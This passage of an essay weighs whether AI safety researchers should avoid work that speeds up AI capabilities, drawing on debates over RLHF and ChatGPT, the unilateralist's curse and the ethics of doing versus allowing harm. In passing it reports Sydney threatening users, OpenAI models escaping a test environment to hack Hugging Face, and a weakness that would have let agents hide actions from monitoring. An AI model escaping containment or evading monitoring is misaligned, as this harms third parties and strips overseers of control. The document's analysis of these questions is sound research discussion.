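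The first figure comes from Christiano's "wild" guess that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years. It is consistent with that guess, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But it covers only one person's contribution, so it doesn't contradict a larger figure for ChatGPT. No row gives a separate estimate for RLHF. If RLHF accounts for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, as Habryka believed, his last estimate implies a speedup from RLHF of at least four to eight weeks.

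Most of the gap between the two guesses for ChatGPT comes from a multiplier that Habryka used. He counted each dollar of new money as three to five times as harmful because he thought it would go much more directly into building general AI than most AI investment does. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. He said he was hugely uncertain about the numbers behind the multiplier.

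The investment total is also uncertain. Another participant calculated that if one technology company spent $50 billion on AI in a year, with salaries of $300,000 and twice that per person on equipment, the money would support about 55,000 people. The companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. He guessed that the major companies together would spend about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 20%, so either ChatGPT's effect was much larger or Habryka's $10 billion is less believable.

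### Was RLHF the reason for ChatGPT's success?

Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular mainly because OpenAI had built a conversational assistant that anyone could use, while earlier models were tools for developers. The public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, so a convenient chat window surprised them. He thought ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

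People who built ChatGPT partly supported him. OpenAI finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model in early 2022, months before the release. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than earlier models. Developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. But the article also calls RLHF the chatbot's "secret sauce". If the base model was nearly a year old, ChatGPT's success came from something OpenAI added later, which could be the interface, the new training, or both.

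The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two models that OpenAI offered to developers. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another participant had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but ChatGPT seemed much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

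This comparison has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI has said that it may train different models on different data, so reinforcement learning may not be the only thing that changed. Second, text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings. Some people use "RLHF" only for training with a reward model and PPO, while others include any training that uses human ratings as a reward. Under the broader definition, both models used RLHF, so comparing them is weak evidence of how much human feedback mattered.

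Habryka found stronger evidence in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which became notorious for threatening and insulting users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the best available substitute for RLHF had produced a chatbot no company could sell, however well it did on ordinary tests. Gwern agreed that tests on tame questions may not reveal how a chatbot responds to people trying to make it misbehave.

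But Sydney is a poor substitute for an experiment, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. It could also search the web, where users deliberately planted material for it to find. Another participant thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Habryka doubted this and offered to bet that more supervised training wouldn't solve the problem. Sydney shows that a company could release a capable chatbot that behaved badly, but not that only RLHF could have fixed its behavior.

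Habryka said he knew of no other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own system for RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he left out because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the time since GPT-3's release at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which makes the lack of imitators more striking. He also recalled Christiano arguing earlier that if RLHF removed an important commercial obstacle, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering.

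Christiano answered that John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would have tried something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, since Schulman was also partly motivated by safety. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly with RLHF, in September 2022, so Habryka's claim was too strong. But DeepMind's work wasn't clearly independent either, because one of Sparrow's creators, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier started OpenAI's team for applying human feedback to language models.

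The older literature has better evidence that other researchers were independently interested in the idea. Ziegler and colleagues cite other groups that had used human judgements as a reward for translation and dialogue. At the same time as their work, a separate group learned a reward from human evaluations of summaries. None of these groups had turned the idea into a general assistant. The evidence supports Christiano's claim that someone else would have used RLHF eventually, but gives less support to the idea that they would have done so by 2022.

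### Could another method have replaced it?

At least one possible substitute for training on human rankings existed before ChatGPT. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on a model's first attempt instead of ranking several attempts. A model then produced many revisions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones that best followed the comments. The fine-tuned model's summaries were about as good as human-written ones. But the method needed a large model that could already follow instructions. In a test that asked models to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, while none of the smaller versions exceeded 9%.

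Schulman said that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT, according to TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an automated summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If accurate, this would support Christiano on the central disagreement, but the summary is a weak source. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, also a second-hand account, reports his view that someone could have built ChatGPT years earlier. This supports Habryka's case, because it suggests that a useful product can go unbuilt for a long time when nobody happens to pursue it.

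Simpler ways to learn from preferences were developed after ChatGPT. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023. DPO uses the same preference formula as the reward model but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log[π(y|x)/π₁(y|x)], which is computed from the language model's own probabilities. A developer can then train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Another method, KTO, needs only a label saying whether each answer is good or bad.

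These methods let developers do without the most complicated parts of RLHF, but all of them still learn from people's judgements, so they aren't evidence that developers could do without human feedback. DPO is also derived from the mathematics of RLHF, so it might not have appeared in 2023 without the earlier work.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers departs further from human feedback, because the reward comes from a program that checks whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no human preference ratings and no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The model became much better at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added supervised examples and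 a reward model based on preferences. During 2025 and 2026, training on checkable answers became a standard way to improve reasoning.

This makes RLHF look less essential to progress in reasoning, where a program can replace the human judge. It doesn't settle what would have happened to ChatGPT in 2022 without RLHF, because no program can check whether a conversation is pleasant or a reply is tactful. Experience using reinforcement learning on large language models may still have made the later work on reasoning easier. Christiano recalled that OpenAI's first language project with human feedback had required a lot of new infrastructure. It isn't known how much of that experience other companies used or would have gained on their own.

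A better test of RLHF's role would have been to release two chatbots with the same base model and interface, one with only supervised training and one with RLHF as well, and compare how many people used each. Even that test wouldn't have shown how much of the later investment depended on when one product was released, or how much that investment sped up AI.

It's also unclear whether the speed-up was bad overall. Christiano thought that waking the public up to AI a week earlier, as ChatGPT did, would do no major harm and might even have been good, because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018. Another participant hoped that alarm over ChatGPT would build support for regulation. Habryka expected regulation to become harder once Google and Microsoft were racing, and he worried about this more than about the weeks lost.

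## Why might safety researchers refuse any work that advances capabilities?

Even with years of hindsight, Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how much RLHF had sped up AI. A researcher deciding whether to start a new project has far less evidence. Some people would therefore rather follow a rule than estimate the effect of each project, and the simplest rule is to avoid any safety work that is likely to advance general capabilities.

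### Versions of the rule

Hendrycks comes closest to defending a complete refusal. He wants safety researchers to advance capabilities as little as possible, to show with measurements that they have done so, and to leave work on general capabilities to the rest of the field. He allows one possible exception if safety research ever becomes impossible without advancing capabilities, because there would then be more reason to accept those advances.

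Other advocates of restraint worry mainly about people who advance capabilities on purpose. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from people at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, is about groups that make AI more capable because they think this will help alignment. When Christiano questioned the essay, the writers replied that they also worried about the side effects of safety work, but less than about deliberate acceleration.

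Nate Soares of MIRI likewise asked people, in *Request* (2023), to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "directly and purposefully for its own sake". He thinks human-level AI will kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing, though he wants them to build it eventually.

A reader asked Soares about research that gives other people ideas for capabilities as a by-product. The reader's example was ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. A published account of its tests may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps, although the reader guessed that this made a difference of a few weeks at most. Soares answered that his request wasn't aimed at people who do alignment work and occasionally, with regret, advance capabilities as a side effect. He still thought that plenty of alignment research might be entangled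 with capabilities, and that some researchers were making trade-offs he wouldn't make.

Another reader complained that everyone would claim this exemption. Soares had already admitted that some people who just want to do capabilities research will call it alignment. He thought the request was still worth making because many others openly work to advance capabilities.

Even Soares, who expects a catastrophe, didn't ask for a ban on work like the honesty method. But the arguments for restraint may support a stricter rule than most of the people who make them want.

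### A rule for people who can't trust their own estimates

Hendrycks agrees that the real aim is the best balance between safety and capabilities. But he says the standard that makes a choice right can differ from the procedure people should use to choose. Drivers stop at red lights to avoid crashes, yet a driver who decides at every light whether stopping is worthwhile will probably crash more often than one who always stops.

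He thinks safety researchers resemble the first driver because the effects of their work are uncertain, the rewards for making models more capable are large, and companies are under pressure to compete, all of which invite motivated reasoning. He also worries that as the field grows to thousands of researchers, almost any project will qualify if they may pursue any capability they expect to reduce risk later. Other people can check a measured effect on general capabilities, but not a private estimate of long-run benefit. He adds that he may just be unusually risk-averse.

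Christiano thinks that refusing all work that advances capabilities sacrifices too much safety progress. He compares a project that yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities with one that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, where a unit of either takes a similar amount of labour to discover. If projects are judged by their ratio of safety to capabilities, none can beat the first. Christiano would instead judge each by its safety progress minus X times the acceleration it causes, where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration. The second project is then better as long as X is below 9.

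Christiano also objects that the rule borrows from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. He thinks the best reasons for that view mostly don't apply here. He doesn't list those reasons, but a common one is that people make self-serving exceptions when they judge each case separately. Hendrycks makes this point, and it seems to apply to a researcher whose salary and reputation depend on the answer.

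The rest of their disagreement is about the size of the harm. Christiano guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about spillover, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. If this is right, most exceptions to the rule would do little damage, and a researcher could misjudge a few without doing much harm. He calls this a rough argument and says the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

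Another participant in their discussion thought it was too low because people worried about AI safety have unusually valuable ideas, with human feedback as the main example. Christiano replied that clever ideas have mattered much less than spending money on larger models. He thought safety-minded people sped up AI mainly when they set out to do so, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. If he is right, Soares's request would prevent more of the acceleration than a rule about side effects, since it forbids the work that causes most of it.

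Christiano himself has some sympathy for a rule against building larger models, or otherwise advancing capabilities, just to study their safety sooner. Such work contributes more to capabilities than other safety research does, because the researchers are trying to improve them. They could also lose little by waiting until others have built the models, since the easy discoveries will remain. By contrast, a researcher who avoids useful safety topics never makes those discoveries.

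### Does work that advances capabilities need stronger proof?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares speeding up AI to stealing, which may occasionally be justified but requires more than a plausible story. The essay argues that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should likewise have an "overwhelming" case for advancing capabilities.

The argument for refusing is that capabilities work brings far more investment, publications, prestige and benchmark records than alignment work does, so many people look for reasons to do it. Someone will find persuasive reasons, whether or not they are true, and any group can advance capabilities without the agreement of the rest.

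Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at the University of California, Berkeley, and at DeepMind, replied that the incentives on safety researchers were often different. He predicted that many would recognise these motives better:

- discomfort at the thought of contributing to a problem that could end humanity
- pressure from their friends and colleagues to work on safety and not on capabilities
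- a taste for philosophical or mathematical puzzles over engineering
- a wish to do something important.

Shah also doubted that anyone had put much effort into persuading safety researchers to advance capabilities. When he looked for such arguments, he could name only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by someone else. He thought much more work had gone into the arguments for caution. Those defending the essay replied that safety researchers are part of the wider world, and that many of them work for AI companies or have friends who do. Shah agreed that status affects people's beliefs, but pointed out that these researchers expect a catastrophe because of arguments from their own community, even though most of the world thinks the idea is silly.

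Neither side had surveyed anyone. One commenter did feel the pull the essay describes, because capabilities work was easier to fund and wishful thinking was hard to resist. Most likely, incentives vary by workplace. A researcher has reason to distrust her arguments for releasing the honesty method if her bonus depends on a product launch, and her arguments for withholding it if her friends all regard capabilities work as shameful. A known bias is a good reason to correct for it or ask an outsider, but not to always hold one side of the question to a far higher standard.

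Shah would have accepted a milder claim, that alignment researchers surrounded by people who admire capabilities work should worry about being biased towards it. He objected more strongly when a commenter suggested that it was prudent not to close an overhang unless one was nearly certain that doing so wouldn't bring powerful AI closer. Shah called it "extremely weird" to reject an action for having any negative effects, regardless of its benefits. Taken literally, this principle would forbid almost everything, including warning the public about AI, since warnings also attract investors. The commenter withdrew the strong claim and said instead that the time lost by closing an overhang usually outweighs the benefits, so proposals to do it deserve extra scrutiny.

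### Do small accelerations grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also argues that small advances are more dangerous than they look, because progress builds on itself. A slight speedup early in exponential growth could bring a lethal system much sooner.

Shah showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose capabilities C grow exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that raises C by a fraction s brings every later level forward by ln(1 + s)/k. If capabilities double every year, a 1% jump brings the dangerous level forward by about five days, whether that level is two years away or twenty. This shift stays constant even though the gap in capabilities widens over time. Shah noted that the "small" push in the essay's graph equaled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe.

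The essay's defenders replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. Elsewhere in the discussion, they made the better argument that an impressive advance attracts money and attention, which can raise the growth rate k itself. If k rises permanently by 1% when the dangerous level is ten years away, that level arrives about five weeks sooner. So a small spillover can grow if it changes how much the world invests in AI, as ChatGPT did, but most safety papers have no such effect.

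The essay also warns that the accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own as negligible. This is true, but Christiano's guess of less than 1% is already for the total.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of careful, well-meaning people can still take too many risks if any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

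Suppose several researchers have the same method, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Call its true value −1. None of them knows this, so each makes an independent estimate with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher will wrongly favour release if her error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of N researchers makes this mistake is 1 − F(1)ᴺ, or 1 − 0.841ᴺ:

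| Researchers who could release the method | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The problem in this example is that the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even though nobody is greedy or reckless and the estimates are right on average.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his decision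 to speak was a mistake.

They propose several remedies. Researchers can share their evidence, take a vote, or release a method only if they believe most of the others who have it would agree. A researcher who can't consult anyone can assume that everyone else has chosen not to release the method, since her decision matters only in that case. Their choice is evidence that her estimate of the method's value is too optimistic, so she should release it only if that estimate is well above zero. If the true values of such methods vary around zero as widely as researchers' errors in estimating them, the best threshold is 0.54 for two researchers and 1 for four.

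With four researchers, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of releasing the harmful method from about 50% to 9%. A good method with a true value of +1 would still be released 94% of the time. This supports asking for a clear margin of benefit, which is a much weaker rule than refusing all work that might advance capabilities.

The example may also overstate the curse for AI safety, because it assumes that researchers err independently. Safety researchers tend to read the same papers and know the same people, so they may make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared source, the chance that at least one of ten releases the harmful method would fall from 82% to about 54%. But shared mistakes are also dangerous, because consulting colleagues won't reveal them.

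How far the curse applies to the honesty method depends on how many people could release it. There is no curse if only one researcher has it, but if nine others have it too, her silence achieves little unless they also stay silent. The curse is therefore a better argument for a shared norm than for restraint by one person. Bostrom and colleagues point to American microbiologists, who in 1974 agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until they set safety guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

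The same mathematics can count against caution. If ten co-authors each have a veto over a paper with a true value of +1, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is also 82%. Most refusals to do safety research aren't vetoes, because somebody else can do the work. But a refusal can have the same effect as a veto if a project needs one particular expert, or if a company won't share a safety method until every team approves.

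*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that society already discourages people from acting alone. Dissenters can lose friends, funding and promotions, and in some places their freedom, so a further norm of conformity would hold back progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have worked badly in the past. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed it, he probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, because most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. But they suspect people remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and add that modern science rewards originality and being first.

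AI research strongly rewards being first, since academics build careers by publishing before their rivals. Inside a company, secrecy and legal review may already provide more restraint than is needed to counter the unilateralist's curse.

### Is causing harm worse than failing to prevent it?

Most people think it is worse to push someone into a river than to leave him to drown. A researcher who releases the honesty method may help cause a catastrophe, whereas if she withholds it, at worst she fails to prevent one. On this view, she should withhold it even if the expected harm is the same either way.

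The distinction between doing and allowing harm is controversial, but many philosophers defend some form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's version, in which the right not to be harmed is stronger than the right to be helped, so overriding it takes more justification. On this view, researchers need a stronger justification for work that would cause harm, but such work isn't always wrong.

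Harming someone doesn't become merely allowing harm because the outcome was uncertain. Someone who poisons a person's meals has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. But smaller risks need less justification. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and few people think it requires an extraordinary excuse. The difficulty with AI is that a tiny risk may apply to everyone alive. In a population of eight billion, raising the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million causes about 80 expected deaths. Lowering it by the same amount saves about 80 expected lives, so the small probabilities don't favour either side.

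The harm would also depend on other people's choices, such as those of the customers who buy the model and the executives who train the next one. Some philosophers have a separate category for removing a barrier to harm that is already on its way, which Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call enabling harm. For example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy pulls the net away. Barry and Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it.

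The honesty method fits this pattern fairly well. Companies are already racing to build more powerful systems, and unreliable models are one of the things slowing them down. If the researcher makes the models more reliable, she removes a barrier. Samuel Rickless would say that she merely allows the harm. Jeff McMahan would say that she comes closer to doing it, because he thinks that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and she didn't make the models unreliable.

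The distinction also makes it harder to excuse harm on the ground that somebody else would have caused it anyway. In Frances Howard-Snyder's example, an SS officer tortures a man to death, but a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. This doesn't make the officer any less guilty. Unlike him, a safety researcher intends no harm and does some good, but the fact that someone else would have done the same work wouldn't by itself excuse her.

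A researcher whose earlier work sped up AI may have a special duty to make it safer. By analogy, suppose someone has poisoned a teapot and can either warn the person about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Jason Hanna thinks most people would say she must give the warning, because otherwise she will have killed someone. But he also thinks the poisoner may not drive over an unconscious man to deliver the warning. Similarly, a researcher's duty to repair past harm doesn't automatically justify causing more.

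A serious problem with any strict ban on doing harm is that it would forbid too much. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that everyday actions have enormous, unforeseeable long-term effects, so virtually anything a person does will indirectly harm many people in the distant future and benefit many others. If the harms count for more because she causes them, the benefits can't make up for them, and she should do as little as possible. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the argument's conclusion is that she should freeze in place until she dies for lack of food. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd. The response they find most promising is to accept, in practice, a demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. A researcher who accepted that duty would look for whichever project helps most and have little use for a do-no-harm rule.

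In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) defends the constraint with a less drastic reply based on ex ante risk, the risk a person faces as judged before the act. If doing harm needs special justification only when it raises somebody's ex ante risk, everyday actions are acceptable, because a trip to the shops is as likely to prevent a distant disaster as to cause one.

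A safety researcher can foresee that work which also improves models may bring dangerous systems sooner. She can also foresee that making models more honest may make those systems safer, and roughly the same people stand to lose or gain. Whether she raises their risk depends on which effect is larger, and the do-no-harm rule was supposed to spare her that comparison.

That makes her more like a surgeon whose operation carries some risk to the patient it is meant to save than like someone who kills one person to save five others. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the public hasn't consented to faster AI, or to facing powerful AI without the safety methods that researchers withhold.

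## What is lost when safety researchers avoid such work?

If safety researchers avoid useful work and AI companies carry on without it, the public faces powerful AI with fewer protections. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* argues that this inaction is the larger danger. The title is a joke about people who, in the author's view, had begun to treat slower AI as a goal in itself.

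### The costs of staying away

The essay describes three degrees of withdrawal. Some people refuse only jobs that advance capabilities. Others also hold back alignment research that might advance them. The most cautious avoid anything that could help the industry, such as investing in start-ups or building applications on language models.

If cautious people refuse to work for AI companies, the companies will carry on with fewer cautious staff. In 2023 the essay's author thought that people who took the risk very seriously would probably build the first human-level AI, and would do it with the utmost caution. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored every run in which its models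 could use tools. OpenAI employed safety researchers throughout, so having them on the staff doesn't guarantee caution, though they may have prevented something worse.

Withdrawal could also reduce the amount and quality of alignment research. Companies that worry about AI risk pay for much of this work, and their researchers have the newest models, a lot of computing power and colleagues who know how the systems were built. According to the essay, people building those systems will also lose interest in alignment papers if alignment researchers shun them.

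It also says there are more qualified applicants than alignment jobs. This surplus makes it worse for a whole company to close its safety team, but it weakens the case against one person refusing a job, since another qualified person would probably take it.

People disagree about how much alignment research needs access to leading models, but some clearly does. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Nobody could have found that weakness from published papers. The people who found it didn't work for OpenAI, but they needed the company's permission, which it could withdraw.

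Safety researchers who avoid such work also lose influence with governments, which pay more attention to warnings from leading AI researchers than from outsiders. The essay's example is a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Its organisers put famous AI scientists at the top of the list of signatories, not Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the danger for far longer but hadn't built leading AI systems. Still, a person can gain this credibility and then leave. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned with dire warnings about AI caught the attention of lawmakers. Someone who had never joined a leading company would probably have had less effect.

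The essay's most important claim is that people will have to know something about how to build a general intelligence in order to align one. On this view, promising alignment work will have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid work with such implications will avoid the work most likely to succeed. This is plausible for methods that use AI to help people supervise more capable AI. But even if every successful method has implications for capabilities, most work that has them may still be useless for safety. The argument gives researchers a reason not to reject a project because of those implications, but they still need another reason to choose it.

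In an online debate about whether to stop AI safety research, one participant supposed that ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and that all are equally good. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, the capabilities workforce would grow by 10%. Safety researchers who advance capabilities only by accident must add much less than that, but if they all stopped, there would be no safety research left.

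The comparison gives a rough upper limit on the acceleration, but safety researchers may have unusually valuable ideas, an objection that also applies to Christiano's estimate of less than 1%. It also assumes that the safety research does some good. If most of it is worthless, as several people in that debate believed, little would be lost by stopping it.

### Judging each case

Steven Byrnes, the researcher who holds back some ideas until somebody else publishes them, replied to the essay by restating its points in more neutral language. He accepted that nearly all the downsides it described were real, though he thought some mattered much more than others and doubted that alignment researchers needed the newest models. He also objected that the essay exaggerated how cautious its opponents were. The people it quoted on the risks of interpretability research, for example, hadn't asked for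 all of it to stop.

Byrnes wants people to judge each case separately and to revisit their judgment over time. Someone might join OpenAI intending to push for safety while doing as little as possible to speed up AI. After a while she should ask what she is actually working on, whether she has argued for what she meant to, and whether her colleagues are changing her views in ways she wouldn't endorse. An investor in AI companies could ask whether the money has bought any influence, and how she has used that influence.

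The essay's author replied that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about timelines and thought only about reducing the risk. Byrnes called this a really bad plan for anyone who thinks shorter timelines are harmful. Some projects improve safety a lot with negligible acceleration, while others improve it little and accelerate AI a lot, and a researcher who ignores acceleration can't tell which kind she is working on.

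The author answered that people were making trade-offs so bad that almost no view about slowing AI would justify them. That may be true of someone who gives up a promising alignment project to avoid speeding up AI by a few hours, but it can't be true of every case.

Byrnes finds his approach stressful to follow and expects never to know whether he is making the right decisions. The approach also depends on private judgement, which Hendrycks distrusts. But a rule to ignore spillover would suit a self-serving researcher even better, because she wouldn't have to estimate it at all.

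### Are people biased towards doing nothing?

The essay suggests that psychology may explain much of the caution. Loss aversion makes people care more about not worsening AI risk than about reducing it. Status quo bias makes them feel responsible for the danger if they do something about AI, but not if they stay out of it.

Psychologists have studied a related tendency called omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over equal or smaller harm caused by action. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the disease but kill some children itself. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000, although it would save lives overall at any rate below 10.

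People also blame acts more than omissions. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who hoped his opponent would eat a dish that would make him ill before a match. Many participants thought the player behaved worse if he recommended the dish than if he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it, though he wanted the same result both times. But Connolly and Reb (2003) criticised how earlier studies had measured omission bias in vaccine decisions, and found little sign of it with other measures.

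These experiments make the author's suspicion reasonable, but they can't show that a particular researcher is biased. In the vaccine experiment, people knew both death rates, so refusing to vaccinate at 8 deaths in 10,000 was a measurable mistake if the aim was to save children. A researcher with the honesty method doesn't know how many lives it might save or endanger. She may refuse because she is biased or has estimated the harm correctly. The experiments also don't refute her if she believes causing harm is worse than allowing it, since they describe how people judge, not how they should.

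Status quo bias could keep one researcher from taking a safety job at an AI company and keep another in a job there that she ought to quit, because to each of them the change seems like the drastic step. Each could check for this bias by imagining herself in the other's position. If the outsider would not resign from the job once she had it, her reluctance to accept it may come more from habit than from a judgement about risk.

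Byrnes mentioned two motives that the author had left out. Some people feel bound by a principle like the doctor's "first, do no harm". Others think it looks hypocritical to build powerful AI at work and campaign against it in their spare time. He also rejected the author's claim that critics of AI companies admit, when pressed, that the companies might be reducing the risk. He said many critics remain very confident that the world would be better off if OpenAI in particular had never existed.

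### Safety jobs at AI companies

Jobs at AI companies are a good test of these arguments, because a safety researcher there gains access and influence by joining an organisation that advances capabilities. For *Anonymous advice*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take roles that also advance capabilities. It received 11 answers.

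The respondents disagreed widely, but even the three most opposed made exceptions. One would tolerate capabilities research by an alignment-focused team that kept its results strictly private. Another told readers to find a company that doesn't push the limits of capabilities or publish its methods. The third thought work on some companies' alignment teams was probably helpful, even where other teams did harm.

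The most optimistic respondents thought one person's contribution to capabilities was tiny. One noted that around 6,000 authors attended the 2021 NeurIPS machine learning conference, so an extra researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000. If progress depended only on headcount, a year of her work would bring later advances forward by about an hour and a half. But she might also help safety by shaping a company's decisions or bringing back knowledge that safety research lacked.

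A more worried respondent argued that headcounts mislead because a few outstanding researchers produce much of the progress. On the same assumptions, even someone a hundred times as productive as the average author would advance the field by only about six days, so this matters less than it may seem for most people. It still matters a great deal for the rare person with a major insight. Another respondent, who generally favoured working at the large companies, thought that someone whose idea would bring human-level AI six months closer should probably not tell her employer.

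The advice depended heavily on the role:

- Junior technical staff learn a lot and contribute little, so two respondents thought such jobs could be worthwhile as training. One of them would approve only if the person kept friends outside the company who worried about AI risk.
- Senior staff have more chance of persuading a company to take safety seriously, but their work also does more to advance capabilities.
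- Raising money for a company or generating excitement about its results probably does harm, one respondent said, unless the company deserves unusual trust. These jobs greatly help capabilities and teach few skills that safety research can use.

Several respondents worried that working at an AI company would change people. One described someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to admire the systems and eventually decides that the danger is overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced her at the start. If this is common, cautious people who join may not stay cautious, and the first loss that *I Would Have Solved Alignment* describes would be smaller than it looks.

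The answers are informed opinions from half the people asked, and readers can't tell which respondents worked for AI companies. 80,000 Hours also had its own position, since its website listed jobs at these companies.

Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, argued that technical safety work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does net harm. He gave four reasons:

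- Safety researchers can't keep up, because the systems become more complex and more widely connected faster than anyone can find ways to contain them.
- Alignment and inspection methods help companies build products, and research on dangerous abilities can inspire other people to create them.
- Competition pushes companies towards commercial work, and managers can order safety staff to do it too.
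- A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

The argument depends mostly on the last reason. Ellen thinks nobody can make a general-purpose AI reliably safe once it is powerful enough, so safety teams achieve almost no real safety. But they make the company look safer, so the rest of society lets it continue. On this view, a good safety team does more damage than a poor one because it reassures people more.

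One critic pointed out that Ellen's first and third reasons could only make the work less valuable, not harmful. The work could do harm only by helping products or giving false reassurance, and the critic doubted that either effect was large enough. Investors and regulators probably can't tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so replacing good researchers with bad ones would hardly change how safe a company looks. A strong team might even alarm outsiders by reporting dangerous abilities early. Ellen thought the point about outsiders was fair and said he would consider it.

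The critic also rejected the premise that safety work must fail. Methods of controlling AI might not work on arbitrarily powerful systems, but they could work long enough for AI to produce useful safety research. Ellen answered that people who say this haven't studied the theoretical limits on control. If he is right about those limits, his conclusion is much easier to defend, but he would need to show that they apply to the systems companies will build in the next few years.

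Another critic saw value even in a safety job with no real power. Someone in that job could watch what the company was doing, get its engineers to think about the risks over lunch, and already be in place if the company's politics changed. She could also expose the company if it behaved recklessly. Ellen called this last possibility his crux. He would have some hope that safety staff did net good if they were willing to blow the whistle, but he doubted they would.

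Staff at 80,000 Hours also disagreed with him, saying that such jobs, including some outside safety, could be the best step for some of their readers. But they removed two of the listings he had criticised and restored links to an article on the risks of working at an AI company.

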